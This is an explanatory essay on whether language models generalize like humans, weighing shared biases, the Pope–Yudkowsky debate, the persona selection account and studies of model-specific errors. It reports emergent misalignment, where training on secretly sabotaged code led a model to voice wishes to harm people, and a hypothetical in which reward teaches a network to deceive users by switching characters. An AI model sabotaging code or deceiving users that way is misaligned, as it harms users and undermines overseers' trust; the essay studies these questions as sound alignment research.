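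Inheritance from human data is a good explanation of how a model could acquire a cultural skew, but it does not show whether the skew comes from pretraining text or post-training. Test artefacts such as the even-split problem also remain a serious alternative explanation. Researchers could measure the effect of pretraining text by training the same network several times and changing only the share of text from each country. If the text is the source, the model's answers should move towards those of people in a country as that country's share rises, even when researchers reorder the answer options.

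## What shared biases say about how models generalize

Generalization is how a learner behaves in cases its training did not cover. In debates about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, some researchers argue that networks trained on human data tend to generalize as humans do. Such networks might acquire human-like values as well as human-like errors. Other researchers think a model could reproduce human behaviour very well and still behave in new situations in ways no person would.

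### From shared errors to shared values

Studdiford and Lupyan asked people and language models questions about everyday events. In a follow-up, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on a table gets colder when somebody turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave the correct answer for stew. Language models were also sensitive to such changes of content, and their accuracy varied partly in line with people's. One could infer that people and models extend familiar patterns to new cases in a similar way, and so will respond alike to other new problems.

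The argument then extends to values. A model that has learned from many examples that people should keep promises would also make the exceptions people make, such as missing an appointment to help at an accident. It would do so even if its training had never covered that kind of accident.

A system could share every human reasoning error and still pursue a goal that no person has. Even among people, judges and thieves are both prone to anchoring but want different things. The argument from shared biases to shared values therefore also depends on the premise that a model acquires values from human data through the same kind of learning that gives it the biases.

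*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared the goals chosen by people with those chosen by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, and found that the models chose differently. Even Centaur, whose training included millions of human choices, differed from people. Its result shows that a model can predict many human decisions without setting goals as people do, although a goal in a learning task is not a moral value.

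### The case for human-like generalization

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) responded to an interview in which Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Yudkowsky had described the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that the size of this space is misleading because developers can reach only a small part of it. He argued that few learning processes work well, and that brains and language models use similar ones, mostly prediction with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. He added that training on human text narrows the range further and makes AI systems "more similar to humans than you'd expect".

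As evidence, Pope cites experiments in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and one in which they trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40. These results suggest that similar training leads to similar networks. They are weaker evidence that networks resemble brains, since none of the experiments involved brains.

Pope also argues that developers can most easily teach a model the behaviour they have the most examples of. Many texts show people acting on ordinary human values, but almost none show a person whose only goal is to duplicate a strawberry, which is Yudkowsky's example of a narrow task.

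This argument is based on the learning process and the data, and it implies, among other things, that models should share human biases. The experiments give it only mixed support because models share some of these biases, such as anchoring, but lack or reverse others.

#### The model as an author of characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Claude's developer Anthropic, propose that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, such as real people, fictional heroes and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant has human-like traits, but the network itself may be quite unlike a person, much as an author differs from the characters in a novel.

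The account also suggests predicting how a model will generalize by asking what sort of character would give the answers in its training examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code that users had requested for simple tasks. The model then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Somebody who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so training on these examples favours malicious characters. The same kind of training did not have this broad effect when users in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, because a helpful character might also comply.

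A study of GPT-4o's internal activations supports this explanation. It found a feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened a representation the model already had.

These findings are better evidence about generalization than shared reasoning errors are, because the behaviour was not in the training examples. They also show that human-like generalization can be dangerous. Marks and colleagues expect harmful behaviour in AI systems to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Their account is a reason to expect AI systems to have motives that people can recognize, but not necessarily good ones.

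### Predicting people without resembling them

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argued that a system can learn to predict people without coming to function as they do. An actress playing someone she knows well can work out which mistakes that person would make and perform them convincingly, though she would not make them herself. Similarly, pretraining rewards a model for predicting human errors, whether or not the model is prone to them.

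Prediction can also be harder than writing. Anyone can choose two prime numbers, multiply them and write down the product followed by the two primes. A reader who sees only the product has to factor it to predict what comes next. Because predicting text is both different from being a human and harder, Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs "ended up thinking the way humans do".

If a model showing a human bias is like an actress portraying a person, a shared bias is weak evidence that models generalize as people do. Bose's framing test fits this view, since gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. Belief bias fits it less well, because it lowers models' accuracy even when the prompt asks only whether an argument is valid and gives them no person to portray.

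Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that a harder task does not imply a different way of thinking, and that describing the training task does not settle what kind of system it produces. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. That reading is correct, but it does not show how a model works before or after it reaches human ability. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that, at the same level of description, people are predictors too, because their brains learn to predict what they will sense next.

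The two sides also disagree about what a model trained on prediction might want. In the interview, Yudkowsky guessed that such a model might come to like things that count as human but are easier to predict than real people, though he called this guess very unreliable. Pope answered that models predict text without wanting to predict it. He compared them to human brains, which constantly predict what their owners will see, yet people do not sit in dark rooms to make this easier. He later conceded that the comparison went a little too far, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings.

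Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares rely on theory and parables in their later book. But the narrower claim that models differ from people in important ways can be tested by looking for errors that next-word prediction would produce.

### Errors specific to models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One of their tests was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so the message's content should not matter. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words and only 13% when they were unlikely.

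For example, suppose the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely as the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their". A system that combines these odds will favour "own" by 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1, and wrongly decode "owl" as "own".

How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13, which is popular online. When the same sentence was encoded with the much rarer shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

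McCoy and colleagues did not give these tasks to people, but they suspect that people have similar, weaker tendencies. For example, people often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter had received the candle. Models' sensitivity to probability may therefore be an exaggerated form of a human trait.

#### Later models

Training models to reason has weakened the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but a difference returned when the tasks were made harder. For instance, when every word began with "i", o1 was better at sorting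 the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

Some of the weakness may come from difficulty finding the right procedure. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generated better instructions for each task, tested them on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and found that the instructions helped most with the less common shifts.

More recent models have other failures that people do not share. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 problems covering 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting faces or connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

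Marks and colleagues attribute strange mistakes to the network's limited ability. If an author believes that water boils at 50°C, an intelligent character in the story may say so too, and the mistake is not evidence about the character's intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the model has human-like values, and it fits the visual failures well. But it also weakens the argument from shared biases, because errors that people make cannot be strong evidence for human-like values if errors that people never make are not evidence against them.

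### Whether a shared output means a shared process

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data. In one task, participants see a series of letters and say whether each matches the letter two places back. People are more likely to give a false "match" for a lure, a letter that matches one at a nearby but wrong position. The models were too, so a test that measured only the lure effect would make them look human-like. But their other errors were quite different from people's, as the first row of the table shows.

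| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False "match" answers to ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Fall in accuracy when a word conflicts with the colour to be named | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.71 | 0.57 |

In the confidence result, the models resembled people more than their output showed. For most of the models, Hou and colleagues could also read the probabilities assigned to the two possible answers. These probabilities separated right from wrong answers about as well as people's stated confidence did, so the models had relevant information that their verbal reports did not reflect.

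Larger models' results were not consistently closer to people's. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra errors from conflicting words nearly disappeared, but the excess of false matches remained. No people took the text versions of the tests, so part of the difference between people and models may come from the conversion to text. The study also left out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

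*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's, but that order effects were weaker and less consistent in models.

Studdiford and Lupyan offer the best evidence on the other side. They examined attention heads, the components of a network that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the object north of somebody was a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation, such as north or south. Across 15 models, switching off the heads most sensitive to content greatly reduced the match between the models' answers and people's, while switching off those sensitive to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random.

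The study concludes that people and models both reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns. Its experiment shows this for the models' human-like answers, but the evidence for people is still only behavioural.

Some of the resemblance may also be temporary. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that models made human-like errors only when they were neither too weak nor too strong for the task. Proponents can fairly reply that a person who learns logic also stops making mistakes without becoming less human. But as models stop making these errors, researchers lose that evidence about how models generalize.

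### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including methods that no person has used. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go this way without any human games, so goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from human text. They still expect post-training to rely mostly on existing characters, because reusing them is easier than learning new behaviour from scratch. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the persona account did not become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They think it could become much less useful as training grows further.

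One of their own examples shows how reward could produce behaviour that belongs to no character. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. The developer rewards it for answering well and for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to answer as Alice but switch to Bob when somebody mentions those Olympics, so the system would deceive its users even though neither character lied.

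Pope answers worries about reward by pointing out that people learn through reward too. Yudkowsky often uses evolution as a warning, because it selected people for reproduction and they ended up wanting ice cream. Pope replies that evolution shaped the human learning process and did not directly shape what each person wants. People like ice cream because eating it is rewarding during their own lives. On this view, developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, although Pope admits that this is difficult when they do not know exactly what their reward system favours. Pope also described reinforcement learning as a relatively small part of training, which becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning's share grows.

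Later training seems to both preserve and change what a model learned from text. The o1 results show that traces of next-word prediction can survive reinforcement learning. But *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many leading models use constructions that English grammar permits but people rarely write. This may be because training for coding and mathematics does not reward text for being easy to follow. If reward can move a model's language away from human usage, it might also make its other behaviour less human-like.

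### Which humans a model would resemble

Even if a model generalized exactly as some people do, its values could be those of a small group. Models' survey answers already lean towards WEIRD populations, and human values include those of tyrants. Pope's emphasis on data partly answers this concern, since training text comes from many people with different lives. But a model that can represent many outlooks does not necessarily act on a fair mixture of them, just as Yudkowsky's actress could play many people without adopting their values.

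On the persona account, developers can influence which character they get. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, and they cite a study in which pretraining on more descriptions of good AI behaviour led to a better-behaved assistant. The assistant's values would depend heavily on which characters the developer admires.

They also want an assistant to have traits that few human characters have, such as comfort with being switched off or working alongside many copies of itself. People have never been in these situations, so there is no established human response for a model to learn. Human-like generalization offers the least guidance where an AI system's circumstances differ most from a person's.

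### A prediction on which the two sides differ

Both sides of the dispute can explain why better models make fewer humanlike mistakes, so comparing error rates will not settle it. A better test would be whether people can predict what a model does after training on a narrow set of examples. Forecasters would read the examples, decide what sort of person would behave that way, and predict that person's actions in a hundred unrelated situations. Researchers would then compare the forecasts with the model's actions, and repeat the test on models given increasing amounts of reinforcement learning.

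If models generalize as people do, the forecasts should remain about as accurate as forecasts about real people. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, they would probably get worse as models become more capable, especially in unfamiliar situations. As an invented example, suppose forecasters are right about people 70% of the time. If they were right 68% of the time about a lightly trained model and 67% of the time about a heavily trained one, that would support Pope and the persona account, while a fall from 68% to 40% would support Yudkowsky.

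The test would need to measure actions as well as stated opinions, since a model can state a character's beliefs without acting on them. It should also exclude tasks the model cannot do, because otherwise a failure to count shapes, for example, would look like a strange motive. Emergent misalignment does not yet count as a successful forecast, because it surprised researchers and they explained it in terms of characters only afterwards.
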